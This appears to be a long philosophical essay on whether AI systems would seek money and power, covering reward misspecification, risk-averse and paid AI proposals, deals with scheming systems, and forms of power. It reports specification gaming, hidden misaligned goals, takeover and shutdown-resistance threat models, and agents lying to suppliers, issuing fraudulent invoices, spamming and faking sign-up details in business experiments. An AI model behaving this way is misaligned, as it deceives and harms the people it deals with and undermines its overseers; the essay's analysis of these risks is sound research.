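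Training could go wrong in at least two ways. Developers may reward the wrong thing, because they can't write down exactly what they want and have to use a stand-in. In one of Thorstad's examples, researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. In another, researchers wanted a system to stack one Lego brick on another but rewarded it for the brick's height, and it learned to turn the brick on end. Carlsmith adds a system trained on human feedback to grasp objects, which learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to the human judge to be grasping them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagines a superintelligent system with the same fault. Asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it gives everyone tumours so that it can test millions of compounds at once.

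A system can also learn the wrong goal from correct rewards, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys, but collected keys and ignored the chests in places with plenty of keys. Another agent learned to harvest trees where there were many, and kept chopping as fast as it could in new surroundings until it had caused deforestation. Carlsmith gives the larger example of evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People came to want things that used to go along with passing on genes, such as sex and status, and many now use birth control.

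Developers might not notice such mistakes before release. Advanced systems are hard to interpret, and a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have good reason to hide this.

### Understanding a value and acting on it

Thorstad accepts that some misspecification and misgeneralization will probably escape detection, but sees no good reason to expect enough of either to make agents ready to disempower humanity. Many of the examples come from very simple systems with hand-written rewards, whereas a language model has learned from text covering nearly all areas of human knowledge and understands instructions and morality well. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, what it would do as a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would consider infecting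 everyone with tumours, it refused and explained that the point was to save lives and prevent suffering.

This is a strong answer to the story of the literal-minded machine. Russell's system would have to understand all of medicine without grasping why anyone wants to cure cancer, and current language models are nothing like that. But Thorstad's test only showed that a model interpreted a careless instruction sensibly after it had been trained. Reward misspecification happens during training, when developers reward behaviour that only resembles what they want, and it could give a model bad goals even if the model understands English very well.

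In 2021, Carlsmith expected capable systems to understand what people want from them, since they would need that understanding to be useful. He argued that the difficult part is making them pursue what people want for its own sake. He imagined sophisticated agents that people have trained to get bananas. These agents might learn very accurately what people mean by good behaviour, and behave well whenever it earned them a banana, while still caring mainly about bananas.

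Better understanding may even make some mistakes harder to spot. The grasping system fooled its judge from one camera angle, but a system with a good model of the judge's beliefs could mislead her about far more. Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o can't rule this out, because a model that could merely predict which answer people approve of would have given the same one. Agents' behavior when they have tools and a reason to misbehave is better evidence than their answers about an imaginary case.

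That does not show that the argument from misalignment succeeds. Its supporters have to show that training will produce agents with severely defective values, and a gap between understanding and motivation shows only that it could. Thorstad is right that evidence from key-collecting agents falls far short of supporting Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. His evidence from language models is weaker than he suggests, but it is still some evidence, since a model that interprets millions of careless requests sensibly has at least acquired a tendency to do so.

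That habit matters more if the AI system is built around a language model. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the language agent, the design that Tarsney describes. It stores its goal as ordinary sentences that people can read. They argue that this lets people predict its behaviour as they predict each other's, from what it seems to want and believe. Their arguments don't depend on whether it really has beliefs or desires.

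They conclude that language agents help with reward misspecification, goal misgeneralization and the difficulty of interpreting AI systems. If the warehouse agent's goal is a sentence in a file, its developers do not have to use rewards to teach it that goal, and a manager can open the file and change it. The agent also writes its plans in words, so the model's output is much closer to what the agent does than it was in Thorstad's conversation.

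The written goal does not fully determine what the agent does, though. A reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper on an online forum asked why it did not discuss attacks on the underlying model, which had worried the designers of an earlier, similar scheme. Developers also train these models with rewards, including rewards for completing tasks, so a model could have habits that the file does not mention. The file may also contain a bad goal. Kirk-Giannini has since stressed that their central claim is about people losing control of an AI system, and an owner who writes "make as much money as possible" has not lost control of it. Even "keep the warehouse's costs down" does not mention paying suppliers on time, so whether the agent does so depends on how the model interprets the sentence and what else it has learned to value in training.

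## Whether more money or power is always better

The fourth step of the argument holds that more money usually helps more, so an AI system that pursues money would not stop early. The word "substantial" in the conclusion depends on this step. But even if every extra dollar helps a little, the benefit could soon become too small to be worth the effort.

### Diminishing returns

The woman travelling to her sister's wedding gained a lot from the sixty dollars that let her take the train instead of the bus. Another sixty might pay for a taxi from the station and save her ten minutes, and the sixty after that would do almost nothing for her. Economists call this diminishing returns. A goal is satiable if more resources soon help little or not at all in achieving it. Getting to the wedding is satiable, whereas proving as many theorems as possible probably isn't.

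The difference matters most when getting more is risky. Suppose an agent with wealth *w* has a 1 − e^(−*w*) chance of achieving its goal. At *w* = 5 its chance is 0.9933, and at *w* = 10 it is 0.99995. The agent could try to double its wealth from 5 to 10, but if the attempt fails it will lose everything and have no chance at all. If *r* is the risk of failure, the attempt is worthwhile only if

(1 − *r*) × 0.99995 > 0.9933,

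so the agent will accept a risk of at most about 0.67 per cent. Offering it unlimited wealth would barely change this figure, because its chance of success can't rise above 1.

An agent that values wealth in direct proportion to the amount will try to move from 5 to 10 if (1 − *r*) × 10 > 5, so it accepts a risk of up to 50 per cent. For a hundredfold increase, it would accept up to 99 per cent. More is better for both agents, but only the one with proportional value would run a serious risk to get more.

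However, satiable goals do not always make an agent cautious. With *w* = 0.1, the agent in the original case has less than a 10 per cent chance of success. It would accept about a 90 per cent risk of losing what little it has for a chance to reach *w* = 10. Diminishing returns restrain an agent once it has most of what it needs, so a system with a modest goal could still be reckless if people kept it very short of resources.

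### Broad and narrow goals

A broad goal covers long periods and large scales, with more always counting as better, while a narrow goal is limited in time and scale. In Bales's example, a stock-trading system would have a broad goal if it aimed to make money with no limit on how much, when or by what means, and a narrow one if it only had to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make one particular trade.

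A system that optimized hard for a broad goal might treat even minor human interference as a threat, since any interference would slightly reduce what it achieved. The system with one minute to give its advice would have no use for control over civilization, and probably wouldn't need it to stop people from interfering.

The case for seeking enormous wealth is strongest when a goal is long-term and has no ceiling, but some goals have only one of these features. Keeping one lighthouse lit for three hundred years is a very long task, but a good endowment and a store of spare parts would cover most of what money could do for it. Winning as much as possible at poker before midnight has no ceiling, but a player with that goal has no use for a power station that would take four years to build.

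Bales notes that many systems with narrow goals could also have a large combined effect that none of them aims at. If ten thousand purchasing programs each reserved a little spare warehouse space, together they might use up all the spare space in a city.

### Making sure

Bostrom argued that even a goal with a definite end point gives a system some reason to keep acquiring resources. In his 2012 paper the system has to make 32 paperclips, and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* it has to make exactly a million. After making them, the system can't be completely certain that it has finished, because it might have miscounted or its memory might be false. Counting again would make it slightly more confident, and better instruments and more computers would help a little more. If no other action has a higher expected utility, the system will keep checking and gathering resources for further checks.

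Suppose an AI system is 99 per cent sure that it has a million paperclips, and each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The next three recounts add 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009 percentage points to its confidence. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so a system that cared only about having a million paperclips would never stop recounting if recounting used no resources.

Crawford (2023), who writes about technological progress, objects that nobody has an economic incentive to build a system like this. Using up resources to become slightly surer would be a terrible investment, and people will pay for systems that take returns on investment into account. If each recount carried a penalty equivalent to 0.05 percentage points of confidence, the paperclip maker would stop after two.

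That is a good reason to expect developers to avoid such goals, but it doesn't refute Bostrom's reasoning about a system that has one. A cost will deter the system only if it matters by the system's own standards. A system that cares only about paperclips won't care about its owner's electricity bill, unless the bill is likely to make the owner switch it off before it has finished.

Risk, however, matters to a system whatever its goal is. If the paperclip maker is already 99 per cent sure that it has met its goal, more resources can add at most one percentage point. If seizing a data centre to run more checks carried a 2 per cent chance that people would retaliate by melting down the paperclips, the system would do better to leave the data centre alone. Bostrom's argument does give a system with almost any goal a reason to seek more resources, but when the system is already likely to succeed,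 that reason is so weak that a small risk outweighs it.

An agent might also ignore tiny gains in probability. Bales counts a system's goal as narrow only if the system is unconcerned about such gains. Most people ignore them in many situations. Someone leaving for work may try the front door twice, but few people would hire a guard to check that it was locked. If the paperclip maker ignored any gain below a tenth of a percentage point, it would recount once and stop.

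### Stopping at good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that meets some standard, without searching for the best one. A satisficing paperclip maker might need to be only 95 per cent sure of its total, so it could stop after one careful count instead of checking endlessly like the one Bostrom describes.

But such a standard only sets a minimum. If an honest plan has a 96 per cent chance of success and a plan to seize a factory has a 99.9 per cent chance, both are good enough. A satisficing agent might choose the factory plan because it thought of that plan first or found it less work. Bales makes a similar point about narrow goals. If a coalition of AI systems could easily take control of civilization, a system with a modest goal might sign a contract to join because that was the easiest way to get what it wanted. As Bales says, this relies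 on strong assumptions about how powerful the systems are and how well they can coordinate.

A satisficing system could also hand its task to another system that does not satisfice. Crawford discusses this worry, which comes from Arbital, and compares it to the sorcerer's apprentice, who was too lazy to carry water and enchanted a servant that flooded the room. Crawford dismisses the worry as piling speculation on speculation. It seems far-fetched for a job like counting paperclips, where building a second system would be more trouble than counting. Delegation is easier to imagine in a research project that takes years, where it might be the obvious way to do most of the work.

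Satisficing is therefore most reassuring when an agent can easily get what it needs honestly. An agent that stops at good enough has little reason to look for other ways to get money if its manager readily approves reasonable budgets. But satisficing offers little protection if approval takes six weeks and the agent could take the money unnoticed.

### Making AI systems easy to satisfy

Some researchers want to use diminishing returns as a safety measure. The most detailed proposal is in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill for the research organization Forethought. It suggests training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, ideally with the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), where *w* is wealth in dollars. A system with this function, which has the same form as the one in the worked case above, would choose $40 for certain over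 an even chance of $100 or nothing.

Developers would then pay their systems and let them spend the money more or less as they liked. Like the agent at *w* = 0.1, a misaligned system with nothing of its own has nothing to lose by rebelling, but a salary would give it something to lose.

Suppose a system thinks a rebellion would have a 50 per cent chance of winning it the whole universe and would otherwise leave it with nothing. It also thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that people would keep a promise to pay it. If it valued resources in proportion to their amount, people would have to promise it about 98 per cent of the universe. For the risk-averse system, rebellion is worth at most 0.5, because its utility can't rise above 1. A promise of $394 is worth

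0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)) ≈ 0.5001,

so $394 is enough. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that this comes to about ten cents a day. Even if the system were ten thousand times less risk-averse, the price would be about $1,000 a day, which could be a bargain for the work of a superintelligent system.

More risk aversion is not always better. A system that was too averse to risk would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than work for a 51 per cent chance of $394.

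Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that the system must think getting paid is more likely than winning a rebellion, and that an extremely powerful system might not. They hope that by then people could have paid weaker systems to help make the powerful one safe. They also consider the objection that a risk-averse system seems likely to reason its way out of preferring a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe. They reply that these preferences, however odd, meet all four conditions of the expected utility theorem, so the system doesn't need to change them to avoid the usual kind of exploitation.

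Their answer about instructions is less complete. A system that cared only about human welfare, and was as cautious about welfare as about dollars, might refuse to do something that would almost certainly help people enormously, because of a tiny risk of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule that future out. Payment would reduce this problem but not remove it. They advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare.

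They also concede that it would plausibly be better to build systems that didn't care about acquiring resources at all. But they doubt that developers could do this, partly because many training tasks will require systems to acquire resources.

### Whether the training works

In practice, developers can train a system only on small gambles, so the caution it learns would have to carry over to a chance of taking over the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of carry-over with hypothetical choices in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to choose cautiously when the stakes were low, then offered it gambles with astronomically large prizes. It chose the safe option about 2 per cent of the time before training and about 70 per cent of the time after training with the two most effective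 methods. That is a large change, but caution would be a poor safeguard if the system still gambled on a takeover even one time in ten, and Zhang and colleagues say the method is not yet reliable.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to make models risk-averse by describing a character instead of giving examples of cautious choices. They wrote first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and trained four models to behave as though they always had these statements in front of them. Two Gemma models took on the character much more readily than two Qwen models. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and turned down gambles the intended character would have accepted.

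On a questionnaire about attitudes to wealth, the trained models answered much as they had before training. As in the worked case, a model can be less willing to take risks for money and still prefer having more of it. All four models also shifted toward preferring immediate rewards, which the researchers had not intended. For this argument, that might even help, since a system that cares mainly about the near future has less use for a fortune.

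Without special training, many recent models treat amounts of money much as the agent with proportional value does. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and measured the guaranteed amount that each treated as equally good. This amount was 7.57 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they classify as perfectly risk-neutral. GPT-5.6 often compared only the expected amounts, and its choices depended surprisingly little on what the prize was or on legal and moral constraints in the scenario. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused to choose in many cases.

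Greater capability does not automatically make an AI system neutral about risk. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more averse to risk.

Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that choices between imaginary prizes are weak evidence about what an agent would do with real power. They also point out that someone who turns down a small chance of a huge sum may dislike risk or may have no use for so much money. Either trait would discourage a dangerous gamble, but a system that only disliked risk would still take the money if doing so became safe.

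### Satisfying cheap wishes

In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Alex Mallen of the AI safety organization Redwood Research proposes satisfying unintended wishes that a system already has. Mallen imagines a system that wants high scores for its work and would seize control of its own grading if it could. Its developers could give it a nearly perfect score on every task, plus a small bonus for doing the task well, provided they did not catch it undermining their control.

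Mallen compares such wishes to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if there were no other way to eat, so most societies try to make sure people can get food honestly. Likewise, a system that received 99 per cent of what it wanted would gain very little from a takeover. It would have reason to attempt one only if it thought the takeover was about as likely to succeed as its developers were to keep their promise.

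In *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, Redwood researchers suggest deliberately giving an AI system a desire that is easy to satisfy, such as a desire for high scores. Accidentally rewarding the system for cheating might then strengthen this fairly harmless desire instead of a more dangerous one, much as a spillway lets floodwater past a dam without damaging it.

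The main objection is that satisfying a system's modest wishes could free it to pursue more ambitious ones. Mallen gives the example of a system in which 90 per cent of the motives take few resources to satisfy and 10 per cent are ambitious and misaligned. Once the first group was satisfied, the system could act mainly on the second, although it would still risk losing its good treatment if its developers caught it. Developers would therefore need to know a good deal about its other motives.

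It may also be hard to find out what a system wants. Mallen explained the scheme to Claude Opus 4.6 and offered it rewards, and it generally denied having its own preferences. In one of two attempts, it reluctantly accepted a charitable donation. Mallen is unsure how much to believe these answers, since a model might deny a wish it expects its developers to dislike.

According to Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), deals do not strictly require diminishing returns and might work with a misaligned system that had less than a 1 per cent chance of taking over. By the arithmetic of the worked case, such a system would settle for about 1 per cent of the universe if it valued resources in proportion to their quantity and trusted the offer completely. That is far less than half the universe, but still more than anybody could credibly promise. With diminishing returns, a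 much smaller offer would be enough, and smaller promises are easier to believe.

### How much money people want

People offer some evidence about whether intelligent agents always want more. *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2022) reports a survey of 7,860 people in 42 community samples on six continents. The researchers asked people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose how much money they would need for it. The options ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, which at the time would have made someone the richest person in the world. The researchers told people to ignore how hard the money would be to get, so the answers reflect how much people wanted, not how hard they would work for it.

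Fewer than a quarter chose $100 billion, and most chose $10 million or less, according to *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, the researchers' own account for CUSP, a British research centre on sustainable prosperity. Cosmos, a science magazine, reports that a majority chose $10 million or less in 86 per cent of the countries. People who wanted the maximum tended to be younger, live in cities and value success and power more, according to Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?*. They were most common in Indonesia and rare in China.

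Some economists replied that wants grow as people satisfy them, so someone who dreams of $10 million today might want $50 million once she had it. They cited work by the economist Richard Easterlin, which used an American study from between 1975 and 1991. Bain and Bongiorno, in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, respond that this work relied on highly selective parts of the data. Even if the economists are right, people's answers suggest that an intelligent agent can turn down most of a free offer of almost unlimited wealth.

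The survey is a much weaker guide to how much an AI system would want. It was about people's own ideal lives, and one person can enjoy only so many meals and houses. Someone who wanted to end malaria could quickly spend $10 million. An AI system with a task like that would have no comfortable life of its own to settle for, so the size of its task would determine how much money it could use.

### Which goals developers have reason to build

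Most tasks that people give AI systems have an end point. Crawford's argument about returns on investment applies here, because a customer who wants a report by Friday has no reason to pay for a system that would spend a month making sure the page count is right. Current failures also tend to concern the task at hand. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of computing them. The desire to score well on the present task is narrow and easy to satisfy, though it would become much broader if a system also cared about all its future scores.

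Carlsmith noted that some commercial tasks last for years, and Thornley and MacAskill speculate that training may push the most advanced systems towards ambition. Bales says that whether AI systems will develop broad goals is an open empirical question. Running a business for ten years requires a long-term goal, but that goal could still have an upper limit, a budget and a requirement to obey the law.

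Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect training to produce goals that nobody chose. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they imagine a superintelligence that cares about perhaps ten thousand strange things. If even one of these preferences could never be fully satisfied, the system could always use more resources, even after satisfying the others. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that satiable goals will arise by default. How much the system would risk to get those resources depends on whether that one preference could outweigh the rest, as in Thorstad's rapid swamping.

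The commercial reasons favour longer-term goals more clearly than limitless ones, but profit is a large exception. Many businesses want as much profit as they can get, and few investors want their fund to stop earning at a set sum, so some owners may deliberately give a system Bales's broad goal.

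## Whether influence, control and capability work like money

The fifth step of the argument extends the reasoning from money to every other form of power. Bales covers it in one sentence, writing that "much the same argument applies" to other ways of seeking power. But money is unusual in that its owner can keep it for years and exchange it for almost anything, and it isn't obvious that a seat in parliament or a large following works the same way.

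### What counts as power

Carlsmith defines power as whatever is widely useful, which makes the fifth step true almost by definition. But under that definition, the step gives no reason to expect an AI system to seek votes, followers or control of a factory.

The alternative is to claim that AI systems would seek concrete things, such as computing power, fame and public office. That is a real prediction, but each item needs its own argument. For example, the usefulness of money is no evidence that public office would help a system whose goal is to predict protein shapes.

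In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues against defining power broadly. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without sacrificing anything, then it is useful by definition. But a supply of birthday candles or the ability to dance the Macarena would be useful in the same sense if it required no sacrifice, and nobody concludes that superintelligent robots will seek either. Under this definition, we also can't tell what power would look like for a system, or whether people would lose anything if the system gained it, unless we know the system's ends.

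Some researchers instead define power as having more options. Under that definition, the claim that power is useful is no longer trivial, but Gallow points out that it can be false. More options take longer to consider, and an agent with far more options than everyone else may attract resentment and competition. A builder might sensibly turn down the right to bid on every job in town if it meant reading four hundred tenders a week and losing other firms' goodwill.

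Tarsney quotes the complaint about triviality and replies that a simple truth can still have practical consequences. On Tarsney's account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or bring them about more reliably, whatever its goals are. An agent that expects to do better from a more powerful position will also make sacrifices and take risks to reach it. Suppose a research system values its present laboratory at 60 and a larger one at 66. To get the larger one, the system would accept up to about a 9 per cent risk of ending up with nothing, since 0.91 × 66 ≈ 60.

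This answers the charge of emptiness, but it doesn't settle how much an agent would give up or risk. If the larger laboratory were worth only 60.1, the system would accept a risk of only about one in six hundred. Tarsney adds that most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and that treating money, energy or computing power as useful for every possible goal takes "quite a bit of idealization". So anyone who expects AI systems to seek a particular thing still has to argue that they would seek it.

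Even if a superintelligent system could easily get all of these things, it might not seek them. Gallow argues that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks would be small has already assumed something about the agent's desires. A system that hated attention would have a strong reason to avoid fame, however easily it could become famous. But greater ability does reduce some drawbacks for almost any agent. A system that can write a persuasive speech in four seconds has more time left for its other projects than one that needs four days.

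### Seven forms of power compared

Money differs from influence, control and capability in how many goals it helps with, how well it keeps its value, how easily its owner can exchange it, and how other people react when someone acquires a lot of it.

| Form of power | Does it serve most goals? | Does it keep? | Does it exchange for other forms? | Does it come at others' expense? | Does it provoke resistance? |
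|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Most long tasks that need things other people sell | Yes, for years | Very easily | Often not, if the owner earns it | Little, unless the sums are huge or the methods dishonest |
| Computing power | Most tasks that need a lot of calculation | Chips last a few years, but an idle hour is lost | Easily, since the owner can rent it out | Yes, when chips or electricity are scarce | Some, mainly over electricity and land |
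| Knowledge and skill | Nearly all, though each piece serves only a few | Yes, though some goes out of date | Partly, as paid work or advice | Rarely, since teaching leaves the teacher's knowledge intact | Little, apart from secrets and weapons |
| Continued operation | Nearly all, until the task is over | No | No, but the system needs it to use any other form | Only when other people want the system off | A great deal, if the system resists shutdown |
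| Social influence | Goals that depend on what people think or do | Badly, since one scandal can end it | Into money and votes, unreliably | Sometimes, since attention is limited | Some, and much more if people feel manipulated |
| Political authority | Some, while hindering others | Until the term ends | Only within the law | Usually, since there are few offices | A great deal, from rivals, courts and voters |
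| Control over people | Goals that need labour or obedience | Only with constant supervision | Into labour and money | Usually | The most |

Computing power is most like money, because a system can rent out spare processors for money or use money to rent more. Continuing to run serves even more goals than computing power or money, because a system that no longer runs can't pursue anything. Tarsney notes that staying in existence also rules out few options, since a surviving agent can usually still choose to do nothing.

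But the fourth step, that more is usually better, doesn't apply to continued operation in the same way. A system with a report due on Friday gains nothing from a guarantee that it will still be running in eighty years. It may have a very strong reason to keep running until Friday and no reason afterwards.

The argument fails earlier for political authority, at the claim that such authority helps with most goals. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Bruce Rushing compare it with money in *Robustness and Resource Control* (2023). They observe that most people would take an easy $10 million, while many would go out of their way to avoid becoming president of the United States. A president can affect carbon emissions and the health of millions, but can't also play professional baseball or live quietly.

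An AI system might still seek political authority, or any of the other things, to exchange it for something it wants more. Bertrand Russell gave the classic account of such exchanges in *Power* (1938). He compared power to energy, which keeps passing from one form to another. He counted wealth, armaments, civil authority and influence over opinion among the forms of power, and denied that any one of them was the source of all the rest. A mining company, for example, might use its profits to buy a newspaper, use the newspaper to win over a minister, and use the minister's licence to open another mine.

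If Russell was right that one form of power can be converted into another, a system would have some reason to acquire whatever form it could get, even one that didn't directly help with its goal. However, these conversions are much less reliable than those in physics. Nobody can calculate how many votes a million dollars will buy the way an engineer can calculate how much electricity a tonne of coal will produce, and candidates who outspend their opponents often lose. Each conversion also takes time and may attract opposition, so a system that needs processors would usually do better to buy them than to run for office in order to subsidize them.

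The sociologist Talcott Parsons compared power with money more closely in his essay "On the Concept of Political Power" (1963). A banknote has almost no use in itself, and a shopkeeper accepts it because other people will too. Parsons argued that political power circulates in a similar way. Most people treat a tax office's demands as binding, so it doesn't have to bargain with each taxpayer or send soldiers to each house. Force backs its authority much as gold once backed banknotes. A government that had to use force on everyone at once would not have enough of it, just as a bank would not have enough gold if all its depositors demanded it on the same day.

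Parsons also denied that one person can gain political power only if someone else loses it. Just as a bank can lend more than it holds in its vault, leaders whom people trust can organize projects that nobody could have carried out before.

The comparison suggests a limit on how much authority AI systems could accumulate for themselves. A system with the only copy of a wallet's private key can spend the cryptocurrency in it without anyone's approval, but authority depends on people accepting it. If a warehouse company lets software assign shifts, the staff work the shifts it assigns. If the software started assigning shifts at the factory next door, the workers there would ignore it. A system could try to fake a manager's approval, but its authority would last only as long as people believed the fake. For now, the easiest way for an AI system to gain authority is for people to give it some,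 which they may do willingly.

### Plans that survive bad luck and opposition

Levinstein and Rushing doubt that such lists are the right place to look. They separate three meanings of power. The first is control over resources that matter to people, including other people's labour, as a president has. The second is being able to reach a particular goal whatever happens. The third is relative to an observer. An agent has this kind of power if an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal should still expect the agent to achieve it.

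They think goal-driven systems will predictably seek only the second kind. Suppose two people are taking a bus to the airport and only one of them has money for a taxi. If the bus breaks down, she can still catch her plane because the money lets her change her plan. Similarly, a good chess player occupies the centre in the opening, long before she knows how she will win, because a strong centre helps against most of what her opponent might do.

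On this view, capable agents converge on plans that withstand bad luck and opposition, but what such a plan requires depends on the agent. A car gets a person to work more reliably only if she can drive, and money is of little use to a man who wants to become a monk. Levinstein and Rushing suggest that a system that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer to keep a healthy economy going rather than seize the world's chip factories, as it does in the usual story, because that economy would keep making chips and improving their design. Or it might scatter tough, pi-calculating microbes across the galaxy, where no single disaster could destroy them all.

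They therefore recommend agnosticism about whether AI systems would seek control over the resources people depend on, until someone knows the systems' goals. They estimate a probability of about 25 per cent that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

The difference between robust plans and particular resources may be smaller than Levinstein and Rushing suggest, since the traveller's plan is robust because she has money. An agent that can't foresee what will go wrong will want reserves that help against many different troubles, and the best reserves keep well and are easy to exchange. This favours money and computing power over fame or office. What the agent wants also depends on where it expects trouble to come from. It will want a spare generator if the most likely threat to its plan is a storm, but it may want some control over people if they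 are the threat. Levinstein and Rushing accept this, and say that a system might turn to aggressive measures if it saw people as a real threat to its survival.

### From the power to act to power over people

Power-to is an agent's ability to do things, which a spare generator would increase. An agent with a hold over people also has power-over, the ability to direct what they do. Bales points out that one agent can gain power-to without anyone else being worse off. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and can do more with her life, but her patients can do more with theirs too. Instrumental convergence is basically a thesis about power-to, while the claim that one party's gain in power is always another's loss is true at most of power-over. So it does not follow from these two claims that people will lose power if AI systems gain it.

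Power-over is not always harmful either. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and where they play, with their consent and for their benefit. Bales reserves the word "domination" for illegitimate power over someone.

Bales describes two reasons an AI system that wanted only power-to could still have to seek power over people. The system might want to use their labour. If it needed a bridge and had no machines to build one, control over four hundred construction workers would help. It might also want to remove a threat, because people who are free to act could switch it off or build a rival.

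Both routes depend on how capable the system is. A weak system can't gain much power over anyone, and one that far surpassed people at everything might have no use for their labour and nothing to fear from them. So power over people is worth seeking only in a middle range of capability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. If AI systems improve gradually, some will presumably pass through it. But this range may not exist, because by the time a system was able to control people, it might no longer need to.

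Bales mentions in a footnote that a system could be strong in some respects and weak in others, and this seems the most likely case. Today's best models write software and solve mathematical problems better than almost anyone, but they still need people for physical tasks such as carrying a box upstairs. If abilities stay that uneven, the middle range would be wide, because a system could be skilled enough to manipulate or threaten people long before it could do without their physical labor.

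Even within that range, force may be a bad way to get what people can provide. Nations sometimes seize each other's goods in war, but they also trade for them, and war can ruin the winner. If an AI system used force, people would probably try to shut it down, with help from whatever AI systems they still controlled. If several advanced systems were competing, people could ally with some of them against the others. For an AI system that needed four hundred construction workers, paying them would be much safer and probably cheaper than enslaving them.

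Trade might also deal with the threat, because attacking a trading partner would put that trade at risk. Bales cites research by the economists Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, who found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely. Trade with many partners can make war more likely, since it leaves each country less dependent on peace with any one of them. Bales suggests that trade might therefore keep the peace best in a world with a single advanced AI system, though people in that world would have no other advanced system to turn to if the peace failed.

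A system that prefers trade could still end up with considerable power over people. Critics accuse both the World Bank and China's Belt and Road lending of controlling poorer countries by economic means, and a rich AI system could control its suppliers this way. A system can also leave people worse off without controlling anyone, for example by buying up most of a scarce metal so that everyone else has less. Bales thinks such effects could become extreme if a system had a broad goal and could take nearly everything.

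### What agents do when people tell them to make money

Experiments in which AI agents run businesses offer some evidence about whether agents move from seeking money to seeking other kinds of power. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in long business tasks, has run most of these experiments. For its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, it let three of the newest models invent and run real companies. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies, with $1,000 and a bank account per company. All 15 had lost money when the test ended.

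GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It sold nothing, spent little on advertising, and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a company's behalf. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, including funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, but advertised so heavily that it lost $203 per company. Neon lost $256. It twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do, and promised customers things it did not yet have.

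Andon Labs remarked that Astra won by working out that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. Even an agent that cares only about money may do very little if it expects its efforts to lose money, much as most people never try to found a billion-dollar company.

Other agents with real money behaved much worse. Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours and told them to "make as much money as possible". According to its *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, and it then began sending strangers invoices totalling more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Almost every agent also chose to sleep most of the time, one of them for over 40 hours without a break. None earned anything. Andon Labs had banned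 unsolicited messages in its own test, which may partly explain the better behaviour there.

Agents have done far better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It is told to maximize profits and told that only its final bank balance counts. The agent finds suppliers, bargains with them by email and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The Arena is a competitive version in which several agents run machines at the same location and can write to one another.

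Petersson (2025) introduced the original simulation in *Vending-Bench*, partly to test whether models could acquire capital, which an AI system would need in many imagined disasters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs. Anthropic's Project Vend, in which an earlier Claude model ran a real shop in the company's office, also went badly. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, the model promised refunds it never paid and told customers it would meet them in person in a blue blazer and a red tie. By November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was finishing the simulated year with $16,484.

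Lying to suppliers is common in these simulations. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported that all three models did it. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had deliberately made up a figure. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

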